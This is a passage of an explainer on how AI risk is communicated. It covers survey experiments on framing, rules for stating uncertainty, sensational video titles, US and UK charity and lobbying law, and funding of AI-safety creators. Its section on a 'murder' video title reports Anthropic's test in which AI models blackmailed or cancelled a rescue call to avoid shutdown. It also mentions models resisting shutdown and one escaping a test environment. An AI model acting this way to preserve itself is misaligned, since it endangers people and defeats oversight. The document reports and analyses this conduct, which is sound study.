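Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that the same laws can deal with both kinds of harm. Safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability could protect teenagers now and everyone later. This is a reasonable argument that a writer can make openly to readers. But they concede that a campaign about present harms might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

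Others share Nicolas Kayser-Bril's fear that they do. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in their title in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different kinds of harm.

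In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the rise was similar in the third experiment (0.25 points). Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms (by 0.18 points). In the second, the same kind of headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

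A reader who learns about extinction risk probably doesn't stop caring about deepfakes, at least during the few minutes of a survey. But Kayser-Bril worried mostly about politicians, not the public. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

### Stating a probability and its uncertainty

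Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence in *Nature* in 2020. The rules are for experts who want to help people decide, as a doctor should help a patient choose between treatments. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) summarises the rules and tests them. Here is how each rule would change the sentence "Experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity."

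1. Inform, not persuade. Writers should help readers make a decision instead of pushing them towards one option. "Warn" implies that the danger is real, so a neutral verb such as "think" or "estimate" is better.
2. Offer balance, not false balance. Writers should give the benefits and costs of each option and make clear where the weight of evidence lies. This sentence offers no options, so the problem here is the word "experts", which suggests that most of them expect disaster. Writers can fix it by naming the group they mean.
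3. Disclose uncertainties. "Could" covers everything from one in a million to near certainty. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, advise writers to pair words with numbers when they describe the future, as in "likely (66% chance)". For extinction, the range to give is the spread of people's answers, because a margin of error would only show how precisely a survey had measured opinion, not how precisely anyone knows the risk.
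4. State the quality of the evidence. Readers may mistake the estimates for measurements, so writers should call them judgments.
5. Inoculate against misinformation. Writers should correct likely misunderstandings in advance. Many people assume, for example, that only a conscious or hostile machine could be dangerous.

The result might read: "In a 2023 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or leave people permanently powerless, at 5%. Answers varied widely. In 2026, a small group of AI safety leaders gave a typical figure of 25% for a similar question. These numbers are personal judgments, because there are no past cases to count. The argument behind them does not assume that AI will become conscious or hate people."

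This version is more than nine times as long as the original sentence, so it suits an article better than a headline. It might also seem likely to make readers trust the writer less, since it expresses so much doubt.

Kerr and colleagues found little sign of that. In April 2021 they gave unvaccinated British adults either a health service text that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination or a version rewritten to follow all five rules. The two groups had about the same level of trust in what they read (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7). In a second experiment, 1,034 British adults read either the government's case for a new nuclear power plant or a balanced rewrite. Those who read the rewrite trusted it slightly more (4.92 against 4.70). In both experiments, the balanced version did best among people who had started out sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power. This is encouraging for a site that wants sceptics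 to trust what it publishes about AI.

The nuclear experiment also shows why campaigners might ignore the rules. People who read the government's version were more likely to support the plant, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so the government's version may have raised it, or the balanced version may have lowered it.

Following the rules may reduce trust more when the subject is AI, because the uncertainty is much larger. Kerr and colleagues mostly expressed uncertainty as numerical ranges, and cite earlier studies in which very wide ranges, or a bare statement that "some uncertainty" exists, reduced trust. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed Americans an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. People who learned that the evidence was low quality trusted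 it 0.25 standard deviations less than those who learned nothing about its quality. That drop is consistent with the aim of informing, because readers ought to trust weak evidence less.

### Reporting what experts think

The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, also advises people on how to talk about AI with friends and strangers. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* gives six tips: start from shared values, avoid jargon, ground the discussion in real incidents, tell your own story instead of following a script, listen first, and keep the conversation constructive.

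Much of the Center's advice fits the five rules. It tells people to avoid hyperbole, admit that experts disagree and be open about their own uncertainty. But Blastland and colleagues wanted readers to reach their own conclusions, while the Center helps people share a conclusion they have already reached. It recommends listening partly because the other person's worries can provide "natural entry points" for one's own view. Its last tip includes telling people that they can write to their elected representatives.

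The wording that the Center offers as a model of plain speech shows the difference. It begins by saying that many experts believe people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, then says there is "a good chance" that people won't be able to control them. The Center attributes the first claim to experts but states the second as fact, though it is at least as disputed. One listener might take "a good chance" to mean 20% and another 80%.

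"Many experts" is just as vague. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger. That report and the Center's wording could both be accurate, because "many" need not mean "most" and experts can predict smarter machines without predicting disaster. But people who heard only the Center's wording would have the opposite idea of what the field thinks from people who read only the newspaper.

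Vague words do less harm in conversation than in writing, because a listener can ask "How many experts?" or "How good a chance?" Anyone who uses the Center's wording should therefore be ready to give the survey figures.

Verbs can slant a report of disagreement as well. "Hinton warned" makes his claim sound right, and "Hinton claimed" makes it sound doubtful. "LeCun dismissed the risk" suggests he hardly thought about it, while "LeCun argued that the risk is small" suggests he has reasons. A writer who wants to be fair can use "argued" for both and then give their arguments.

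### How frightening to be

The Center for AI Safety advises against scaremongering because people despair when they see no source of hope. It suggests mentioning good news, such as governments beginning to test major AI models. Under the five rules, this news belongs in an explainer if it helps readers judge the danger, whether or not it cheers them up.

Some critics blame exaggerated fears on human-like descriptions of AI, such as "how the model thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asking 815 people in the United States questions about AI before and after they read several pages. Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of chatbots' underlying models or of recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer language. The choice of language made little or no difference to their views.

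The other 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did change. They had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for this part, and they asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. The result about society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times. What a writer tells people about the danger seems to matter more than whether the writer says that an AI "thinks".

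A writer who wants to inform can still frighten readers. A 5% chance of extinction is frightening, and describing it too calmly could mislead them. The fear becomes a problem if it depends on something the writer left out, so that readers would feel tricked if they learned the missing detail.

### "Blackmail" or "murder"

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for his YouTube channel Species, tries to frighten his viewers. He told an audience in Berkeley that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". One of his videos, about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown, flopped at first. By his account, it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper. Social Discovery's *Species*, a page of statistics about the channel,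 lists what appears to be the same video as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown".

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes a real experiment in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email agents at a fictional firm. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was in mortal danger, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. The article reports that the models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. If anything, the title understates the result, since most of the models cancelled the call.

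The word "murder" is defensible with an explanation. Salib, a law professor, also uses it, but he explains that he means the models acted purposefully, without claiming that they had "true" intentions. In their written reasoning, the models linked the executive's death to their own survival, though Salib notes that such reasoning may not reflect why a model acts.

"Literally" is wrong, because there was no executive. As the software developer Simon Willison noted, Anthropic headed its chart of the results "Simulated Lethal Action Rates". According to Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the company also called the scenario "extremely contrived" and said its researchers had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". People who see only the title learn none of this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems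 scheme against people, complains that researchers often overinterpret such findings and that the press then reports them with great fanfare. The paper does not dismiss scheming as impossible or even unlikely in future models.

Viewers who watched the video could learn a good deal from it. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, a document that appears to belong to the video, gives a source for each main claim. One claim is that direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Another is that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of cases when it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it believed it was in a test. The second finding weakens the most obvious objection to the experiment, that the models knew it was a test and were only playing along.

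Other lines go too far, such as the document's claim that the researchers "didn't even HINT" at blackmail. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but most people would say the researchers hinted at it by planting emails about the executive's affair and, in some versions, about colleagues who had already failed to change his mind.

Spartz can fairly reply that the milder title informed hardly anyone because so few people watched. If nine in ten viewers understood that the death was simulated, nine million people learned about an important experiment, and one million came to believe that an AI had tried to kill a real employee. Nobody surveyed the viewers before and after, so the actual proportion is unknown. It is also uncertain how many viewers that one word attracted, since a video can become popular for other reasons.

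A title such as "In a Simulation, AI Chose to Let a Man Die" would have kept the frightening part and prevented the worst misunderstanding. It might have drawn fewer viewers, but someone who wants to inform should accept that loss. By the summer of 2026, video makers also had less need for a story about a fictional executive, because the OpenAI model in the story Engagious recommended had actually escaped its test environment.

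## Calls to action and the legal limits on them

Someone who has watched a video about an AI that let a man die may want to know what to do about it. A project can offer that viewer a book list, a petition or the name of a candidate. These options commit the project to very different things, and the law limits some of them if the project is a charity.

### From a reading list to an endorsement

Here are five calls to action about AI risk, in order of how far they commit the project that makes them:

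1. A reading list: "To learn more, try these two books. The second is by a critic of the first."
2. A menu that includes opposed options: "You could join a group that wants a pause, join one that opposes new rules, or retrain as a safety researcher."
3. A recommended option: "Governments should slow AI down. Please support a group that campaigns for this."
4. A letter template for a named bill: "Send your state senator this letter asking for a yes vote on SB 1047."
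5. An endorsement: "Vote for Senator Smith, who supported SB 1047."

How much a project asks of readers has little to do with how far it commits itself to a policy. A project that asks readers to ring their representative tomorrow and say what they think about AI is asking for some courage, but it commits itself to no policy. If it asks them to sign a petition for a ban, which takes a few seconds, it commits itself fully to the ban.

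AISafety.info has promised not to advocate a particular policy, but it can still list ways to help. Steven Kaas, who posts as steven0461, has shared an *AISafety.info "How can I help?" FAQ* with forum readers. The question assumes that the danger deserves some effort, a view AISafety.info holds openly. Suggestions to study the subject, volunteer or donate to research would keep the promise, because people who disagree about a pause could all follow them, but a list whose policy groups all wanted a pause would break it.

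In November 2026, Wiblin published a list of seven projects for the public in an 80,000 Hours article. Readers could start any of them that week. They include talking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting on social media, and writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives. He offers them as ways to build pressure for a particular response. He thinks the US government should make AI risk a top priority and could agree with China to "pace" development. He lists concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage as ways to stop China from racing ahead if it refused. A reader who fears AI but also fears that sabotage could start a war would find no project on the list for opposing it. The article therefore belongs at the third step.

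One of Wiblin's requests is nearly neutral when taken literally. He says that someone is funding bot farms on X to make opposition to regulation look popular, and he wants ordinary people to respond by posting "their actual views". The request covers people who want AI to develop faster, though he clearly expects most posts to call for caution. A neutral project could make the same request, but it would have to recommend different videos from the three Wiblin suggests sending to friends, one of which is called "Why are we sprinting off the AI cliff?"

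ControlAI's home page demands a ban and has a button for contacting a representative, which makes it just short of a letter supporting a named bill. ControlAI says it informs millions of people, helps tens of thousands contact their representatives and briefs hundreds of policymakers. It partly credits "thousands of messages" from the public for its support from more than 125 UK lawmakers. This is plausible but hard to check, because ControlAI was also briefing lawmakers, and nobody knows how many would have signed without the messages.

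ControlAI's headline also shows how a demand can affect the information presented with it. The group writes that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", but the one-sentence expert statement of 2023 only listed the two together as priorities. Someone can want governments to work on both dangers without thinking they are equally large.

### What counts as education under US law

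Many AI safety projects in the United States are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, or belong to one, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Education is one of the purposes that qualify for this status. Under the Treasury's regulation, an organisation can argue for a viewpoint and still count as educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinion. An organisation that mainly presents unsupported opinion does not count as educational.

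The "full and fair" test is close to the idea of informing, but a federal appeals court found it too vague in 1980. *Big Mama Rag* was a feminist newspaper in Denver whose editors refused to print material that they thought would damage the women's movement. The Internal Revenue Service denied it a tax exemption, partly because it was so committed to one side. In *Big Mama Rag v. United States*, the judges could not tell which organisations counted as advocates and so had to meet the test, or what they would have to publish to pass it. They thought looking for a clear line between facts and unsupported opinion was futile, and objected that whether a text lets people form their own opinion depends on who reads it. With a test this vague, officials could favour views they liked, which the First Amendment forbids.

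The IRS responded with what it calls the methodology test, which it published in its final form in 1986. Officials look at how an organisation argues and ignore which side it takes. Any of four signs suggests that its method is not educational:

- Views without factual support make up a significant part of its communications.
- It distorts the facts that it offers in support of its views.
- It makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging language, and bases its conclusions more on strong emotion than on objective evaluation.
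- It does not try to help its audience understand, because it ignores what they already know about the subject.

Courts have treated this test more favorably. In 1983 the same appeals court held that the newsletter of the National Alliance, a white supremacist group, was not educational under any reasonable definition. The judges thought the methodology test reduced the vagueness, but did not need to decide whether it was clear enough. The US Tax Court upheld the test in 1994. The third sign still requires officials to judge how emotional a text is, which is hard to do consistently. A sentence such as "AI could kill your children" is emotional, but it might also be the conclusion of a careful argument.

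None of the four signs concerns balance, so a one-sided text can still be lawful education. AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* says little about its critics but would almost certainly qualify, because it explains its reasons calmly to beginners. A charity that published only the sceptics' case with the same care would also qualify.

Distorting facts is riskier than leaving out the other side. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition from the campaign group Ekō, tells readers that some of the most powerful AI systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". AI companies don't set out to build such systems. Researchers worry because some models have resisted shutdown in tests although nobody designed them to. A charity would be unlikely to lose its tax exemption over one sentence like this, since the IRS looks at its communications as a whole, but the sentence misinforms readers about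 what makes the problem hard.

### When a call to action becomes lobbying

A US charity can lobby as long as lobbying isn't a substantial part of what it does. Nobody can say exactly where "substantial" begins, so in 1976 Congress let charities choose a fixed spending limit instead, under section 501(h). The Treasury wrote detailed definitions for charities that choose it. For them, a message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it does all of the following:

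1. It refers to specific legislation, which can be a bill or a proposal that nobody has introduced yet.
2. It reflects a view on that legislation.
3. It encourages people to act on it, for instance by asking them to contact a legislator, giving a legislator's address or supplying a petition.

Direct lobbying is communication with legislators or their staff, and it needs only the first two elements.

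The Treasury's examples show how much a charity can say without lobbying. In one, a pamphlet calls a bill to ban guns outrageous and tells readers it would make criminals of them and their families. This isn't grassroots lobbying, because the pamphlet doesn't include a call to action. In another, a charity gives people a coupon to send to their legislators with the words "I support a drug-free America". This isn't lobbying either, because the slogan doesn't refer to specific legislation. But if a charity tells readers in one state that their legislature should pass a law like another state's, it has referred to specific legislation, even if no such bill exists in the readers' state.

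By these definitions, a charity could call SB 1047 the best bill ever written and explain why, as long as it didn't urge readers to act. It could also ask readers to tell Congress that they want AI to be safe. If it praised SB 1047 and gave a state senator's telephone number, it would be lobbying. Ekō's petition, which asks governments to protect human dignity and hold powerful AI companies accountable, resembles the drug-free coupon. ControlAI's page would probably count as grassroots lobbying if a US charity published it, because a prohibition on superintelligent AI is a fairly definite proposal and the page's button leads straight to a representative.

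Many AI campaigners want an international agreement. For lobbying purposes, a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the President's representative begins to negotiate it. Before then, a charity can ask people to demand a treaty without this counting as lobbying, provided it doesn't also ask for a domestic law.

There is also an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. The name is misleading, because the work can take a position on legislation. The Treasury gives the example of a report that analyses the costs and effects of using pesticides without limits, controlling them and developing alternatives, then concludes that the harm outweighs the benefits and that legislators should act promptly. The report qualifies because it gives readers enough facts to disagree with its conclusion. A project that takes a position on legislation without giving such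 facts doesn't qualify.

A charity could do the same for a pause in AI training. It could compare a pause with licensing and with no new rules, recommend the pause, and even name a bill, without any of this counting as lobbying. It would lose the exception if it sent the report only to people who already favoured a pause, or if it told readers to write to their senators. The exception requires a "sufficiently full and fair exposition", a phrase the Treasury reused after the judges in *Big Mama Rag* had found it too vague, so a charity relying on it can't be certain what its report has to include.

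The rules are also old, and the one on paid advertising doesn't mention online video, where several AI campaigns now pay for sponsored content. It covers advertisements on television, radio and billboards and in newspapers and magazines. In the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, some of these advertisements count as grassroots lobbying even if they lack one of the usual elements.

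### How much a charity can spend on lobbying

A charity that chooses the fixed limit calculates it from its yearly spending on its exempt purposes. For a charity that spends $1.2 million, the calculation is:

- 20% of the first $500,000, which is $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000, which is $75,000
- 10% of the remaining $200,000, which is $20,000

The total is $195,000, and at most a quarter of it, $48,750, can go to grassroots lobbying. This total matches the IRS's published schedule, which sets the limit for charities that spend between $1 million and $1.5 million at $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million. Larger charities can add 5% of spending above $1.5 million, until the limit reaches $1 million at a budget of $17 million.

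The charity in the example could spend $48,750 on letter templates and $146,250 on its own meetings with legislators, or all $195,000 on the meetings. It would owe a 25% tax on anything above a limit. If it regularly spent more than 150% of a limit over four years, it would lose its exemption.

If AISafety.info were a separate charity with its usual budget of about $144,000 a year, it could spend up to $28,800 a year on lobbying, including up to $7,200 on grassroots lobbying. Because Ashgro hosts the project, any lobbying it does would instead count toward Ashgro's limit.

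These sums go further online than Congress could have expected in 1976, when a letter campaign meant printing and postage. A template on a web page might take an employee a day to write and reach a million people. Volunteers' unpaid work doesn't count towards the limit because it costs nothing. But if a charity hasn't chosen the fixed limit, the IRS can consider volunteers' time when it decides whether the charity's lobbying is substantial. A volunteer project that wants to lobby occasionally should therefore make sure that it or its host has chosen the fixed limit.

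However little it spends on lobbying, an organisation can't be a 501(c)(3) charity if its main objective can be achieved only through legislation and it campaigns for that objective. A group that exists to get Congress to ban superintelligent AI would therefore struggle to qualify. It would have a much better chance if it existed to reduce the danger and supported a ban as one of several ways to do so.

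### Candidates and voter guides

A 501(c)(3) charity may not endorse a candidate for public office or take part in any campaign for or against one, however small its involvement.

A charity can break this rule without telling anyone how to vote. In 1978, the IRS ruled that a conservation group had campaigned by publishing a guide to how members of Congress had voted on land conservation. The group did not praise or criticise anyone, but the guide counted as campaigning because it covered only one area of concern. A charity that published candidates' positions only on AI would run the same risk, even if its guide was accurate and covered every candidate. Giving a wide range of issues equal treatment would be safer, but few AI safety projects know enough about other issues to do that.

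Timing also matters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation" on 10 November 2026, after people had voted. An October article praising the same candidates could have looked like a hint about how to vote.

Most candidate endorsements therefore come from political committees and the groups behind them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes two rivals: Leading the Future, which campaigns for the AI industry, and Public First Action, which accuses Leading the Future of privately fighting all regulation.

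### Education and campaigning in the UK

The Charity Commission for England and Wales sets no limit on how much a charity can spend on campaigning. Under its guidance, CC9, a charity can campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purpose. It can use emotive material if it is accurate and supported by evidence. But a charity can never support a party or candidate, and political activity can't become the reason it exists, so a group founded only to win a ban on superintelligent AI could not be a charity in England.

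The Charity Commission defines education more narrowly than the IRS does. A US organisation can argue for a viewpoint and still be educational, whereas in England promoting one side of a controversial question is not education, though it may serve some other charitable purpose. In 2019, for example, the Commission issued an official warning to the Institute of Economic Affairs, an educational think tank, over a Brexit report it considered insufficiently balanced. The Commission later withdrew the warning.

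In *Southwood v Attorney General* (2000), the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to a project to educate the public about demilitarisation. The judges did not object to teaching that starts from the premise that peace is better than war. They refused because the project also assumed that disarmament was the way to secure peace, which is a political question. An educational charity for AI could likewise assume that human extinction would be bad, but not that halting AI development is the way to prevent it.

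*A case for AI safety* falls between these two premises because it argues for a disputed claim about the danger but recommends no policy. An English charity that published it as education would be wise to add more of the critics' reasons. The charity could also register for a different purpose, such as saving lives, and openly try to persuade people that the danger is real.

### The Center for AI Safety's course and campaign

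The Center for AI Safety, a 501(c)(3) charity, shows how closely teaching and campaigning can be linked. On 13 October 2026, its newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced the launch of a free introductory course on AI safety, hosted by the learning platform Coursera, and of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI.

People who join Team Human sign a two-sentence statement that calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* also proposes that governments track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and that a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries comply. Team Human's public leaders are video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt. The Center for AI Safety will deliver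 the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A few days before the newsletter came out, the Center (2026) had announced three initiatives to mobilise creators, the music industry and others, a description that fits Team Human.

The course and the campaign are on different websites, so a student can take the course without seeing the petition. But the Center for AI Safety introduced both to the same readers on the same day, and it treats teaching and advocacy as parts of the same mission. On the website that includes its *Field Building Projects*, the Center describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy, and counts educational resources for newcomers as field-building.

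The Center has a separate body for lobbying, the CAIS Action Fund. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the fund can lobby without limit for its purposes, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. It can also support candidates, as long as this isn't its main activity. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, dates the fund's formation to July 2023 and lists two employees and revenue of $718,870 for that year. The fund has its own executive director, Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress, according to its *Action Fund Team*. It works on particular bills, such as California's SB 1047. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, quotes an Action Fund lawyer thanking the state's senators for supporting that bill.

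The charity is collecting signatures for a worldwide slowdown, a bolder demand than the Action Fund, the lobbying body, makes. The Action Fund says it wants to maintain US leadership in AI and guard against national security threats. The charity can make its demand because US tax law restricts lobbying, and a bold demand isn't necessarily lobbying. Team Human's statement mentions no bill, and a call for a treaty that nobody is negotiating doesn't count as lobbying.

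The Center has less room than this suggests. Chip tracking and limits on how companies build new AI would probably need legislation, so the IRS could treat the plan as a set of specific proposals. The Center would then have to count the campaign's costs towards its limit, which a large charity could probably afford to do. The Center's newsletter reported in late September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. If that dialogue became a treaty negotiation, the same petition could count as lobbying even if its wording stayed the same.

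These limits barely apply to another campaign the Center led. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center released a statement criticising the risks the company takes. A campaign against a company's conduct isn't lobbying unless it also supports or opposes legislation. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on the statement and disclosed that the Center had led it. That disclosure matters because anyone who relied on the newsletter for news of Anthropic was hearing from one side of the dispute.

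### One organisation or two

US law makes it fairly easy to teach through one organization and lobby through another. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying, partly because a charity can set up a 501(c)(4) affiliate to lobby for it. The two must be separate legal entities, and the charity must keep records showing that tax-deductible donations don't pay for the affiliate's lobbying. They can share staff and offices if they divide the costs properly.

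A second organisation makes sense for a group that lobbies every week or wants to endorse candidates. For a small project it is mostly a burden, because it needs its own board, accounts and tax returns, and a project that can barely pay its editors has better uses for the money. If the project wants to support a bill once a year, it can do so as a single charity within the fixed limit.

Separate bodies do much less to protect readers' trust. Few people who distrust lobbyists will look up a group's tax status, and the Action Fund has the Center's initials in its name. Ekō's petition names both Ekō Education Fund and Ekō, and signers agree to receive updates from both about similar campaigns. The two are one organisation to someone who receives the emails. Separation can also be purely formal. Transformer reports that the AI company Perplexity, which is barred from spending money on elections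 because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

A completely different name for the campaign would make the educational project look more independent, but readers who later discovered the connection might lose even more trust, as Trump supporters did when *Nature*'s endorsement surprised them. A project that runs both explainers and a campaign should therefore tell readers of the explainers about the campaign. It should also give the explainers' editors the final say over their text, so that a campaigner can't remove an inconvenient paragraph before a vote.

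AISafety.info can avoid most of this work by leaving lobbying to others. It could still answer "What can I do?" by linking to groups that campaign for a ban, want narrower rules or oppose both, with a sentence on what each group wants. A US charity could publish that page without using any of its lobbying allowance, as long as the links led to general information about the groups and not to letters about a bill.

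## Funding, paid creators and disclosure

A project that stays within every limit on lobbying still needs money, and its funders usually have views about AI. They rarely need to tell creators what to say. A foundation that wants the public to worry about superintelligence can fund only videos on that subject and choose creators who are already worried, then get the videos it wants while letting them write freely.

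### Six kinds of influence

Funders can influence an explainer in at least six ways, listed here from the least control over the text to the most:

1. Topic: The funder pays for work on a subject and leaves everything else to the creator.
2. Selection: The funder chooses which creators to pay, and can prefer those who agree with it.
3. Renewal: A creator who hopes for another grant avoids conclusions that might cost it.
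4. Quota: The creator must devote a set share of their work to the subject.
5. Script: The funder supplies lines or helps to write the text.
6. Approval: Nothing comes out until the funder agrees to it.

Editorial independence means that funders don't control what writers or creators say. A promise of it normally stops funders from supplying scripts or requiring approval, but still lets them choose the topic and the people, which may affect the public more. Suppose 100 video makers apply for money to cover AI, half of them alarmed and half sceptical, and a funder picks ten from the alarmed half. All ten can truthfully say that nobody told them what to think, but the funder's selection will probably result in ten videos that sound the alarm, whereas vetoing one script would have changed only one video.

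Renewal is the hardest to classify because its effect depends on the creator's finances. A creator with a large audience and several sponsors can ignore it, but one who has quit a job to make videos about AI probably can't.

### Grants for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, will spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. A new fund will give the money to newsrooms and other reporting projects. Tarbell gets some of its own money from the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. Tarbell says on a fundraising page, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, that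 it accepts no anonymous donations above $10,000.

Tarbell already gives small grants to individual reporters. Recipients keep "complete autonomy over their reporting", according to Creative Writing News, which advertised the grants. The June 2026 round offered $1,000 to $20,000 for stories in six areas, including the accountability of leading AI companies, effects on labor, and AI in government and armed forces (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Tarbell therefore chooses the topics and lets reporters reach their own conclusions. A recipient could report that fears of extinction are overblown, but a story about a hospital that uses AI to find tumours earlier would not fit easily into the six areas.

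The new fund needs stronger safeguards than the small grants do. A freelancer who displeases Tarbell loses at most the next grant, but a newsroom that has hired two reporters with Tarbell's money has to find their salaries elsewhere or let them go if it loses that funding. An editor can reduce that pressure by asking for several years' money in advance.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which has urged political committees on the AI safety side to be more open about their donors. This is some evidence that a shared outlook doesn't prevent criticism.

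### Paying video makers

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched its media accelerator in 2025, and that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Anyone who looks up the programme's page, Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, can see the funder's position, because the page describes AI companies as "recklessly racing unchecked" to build systems they have no way to control. A copy of the call on a job board, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Digital Media Accelerator*, asks for creators who already have a following and want to raise awareness of AI risk. A video maker who thinks the companies are behaving responsibly is unlikely to apply, so much of the selection happens before the institute reads any applications.

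The first round of the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco, ran for eight weeks in early 2026 and paid for flights, housing, meals and production costs, plus a stipend, according to the listing *The Frame Fellowship*. In return, at least 60% of what fellows made during those weeks had to be about AI's effect on society. This requirement was broad enough to include videos about automation at work as well as catastrophe, and a fellow could even have met it by arguing that talk of extinction is hype. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, covers AI mainly through its effect on jobs.

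Fellows also had a financial reason to avoid that argument, because those who wanted to keep making videos for a living could see which organisations paid for such work. Frame's founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the programme chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, and that they made over 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views. Afterwards 60% of the fellows, or about seven people, received funding, contracts or partnerships from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and others. ControlAI was also a partner in the fellowship, according to a fellow's fundraising page on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects. There is no evidence that any fellow softened a video to please a future client.

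The second round, from September to November 2026, brought some fellows closer to campaign groups. *Meet the Fellows* introduces 14 people, six of whom were to work with a particular organisation, such as the Center for AI Safety or Humans in Control. Frame's founder had earlier advertised a track that would "embed promising fellows to amplify your messages". A creator in that position is doing communications work for the organisation, and people who follow the creator for a personal view of AI should know that.

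Supporters argue that these programmes are cheap. Mox, one of the organisations behind Frame, calculated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewers' time. At that rate, the Future of Life Institute's monthly $100,000 would buy 200,000 hours. The calculation does not distinguish between careful explanation and scaremongering.

### Sponsored videos and shared scripts

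ControlAI pays other channels to reach audiences it doesn't have. The videos on its own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI could presumably have bought ordinary advertisements, but a sponsored episode also benefits from some of the trust that viewers have in the presenter.

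Hank Green, who made that SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he tries to show viewers several sides of the AI debate. He cited unsponsored interviews on his own channel, with guests ranging from critics of AI hype to a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", he wrote, but added that the technology is very weird. Green's statement is good evidence that ControlAI didn't buy his opinion. It helps viewers of the sponsored episode less, because many will never see the interviews or learn that the presenter doubts his sponsor's main claim.

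A sponsor can also help write the script. Arthur Frost, a writer at the animation channel Rational Animations, wrote a script about AI progress with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. The forum post *RA x ControlAI video* discloses this arrangement. One reader still objected to the ending, which asks viewers to support ControlAI, and would have preferred a general account of what people can do. The reader's concern was that recommending one group ties the channel's reputation to whatever that group does later.

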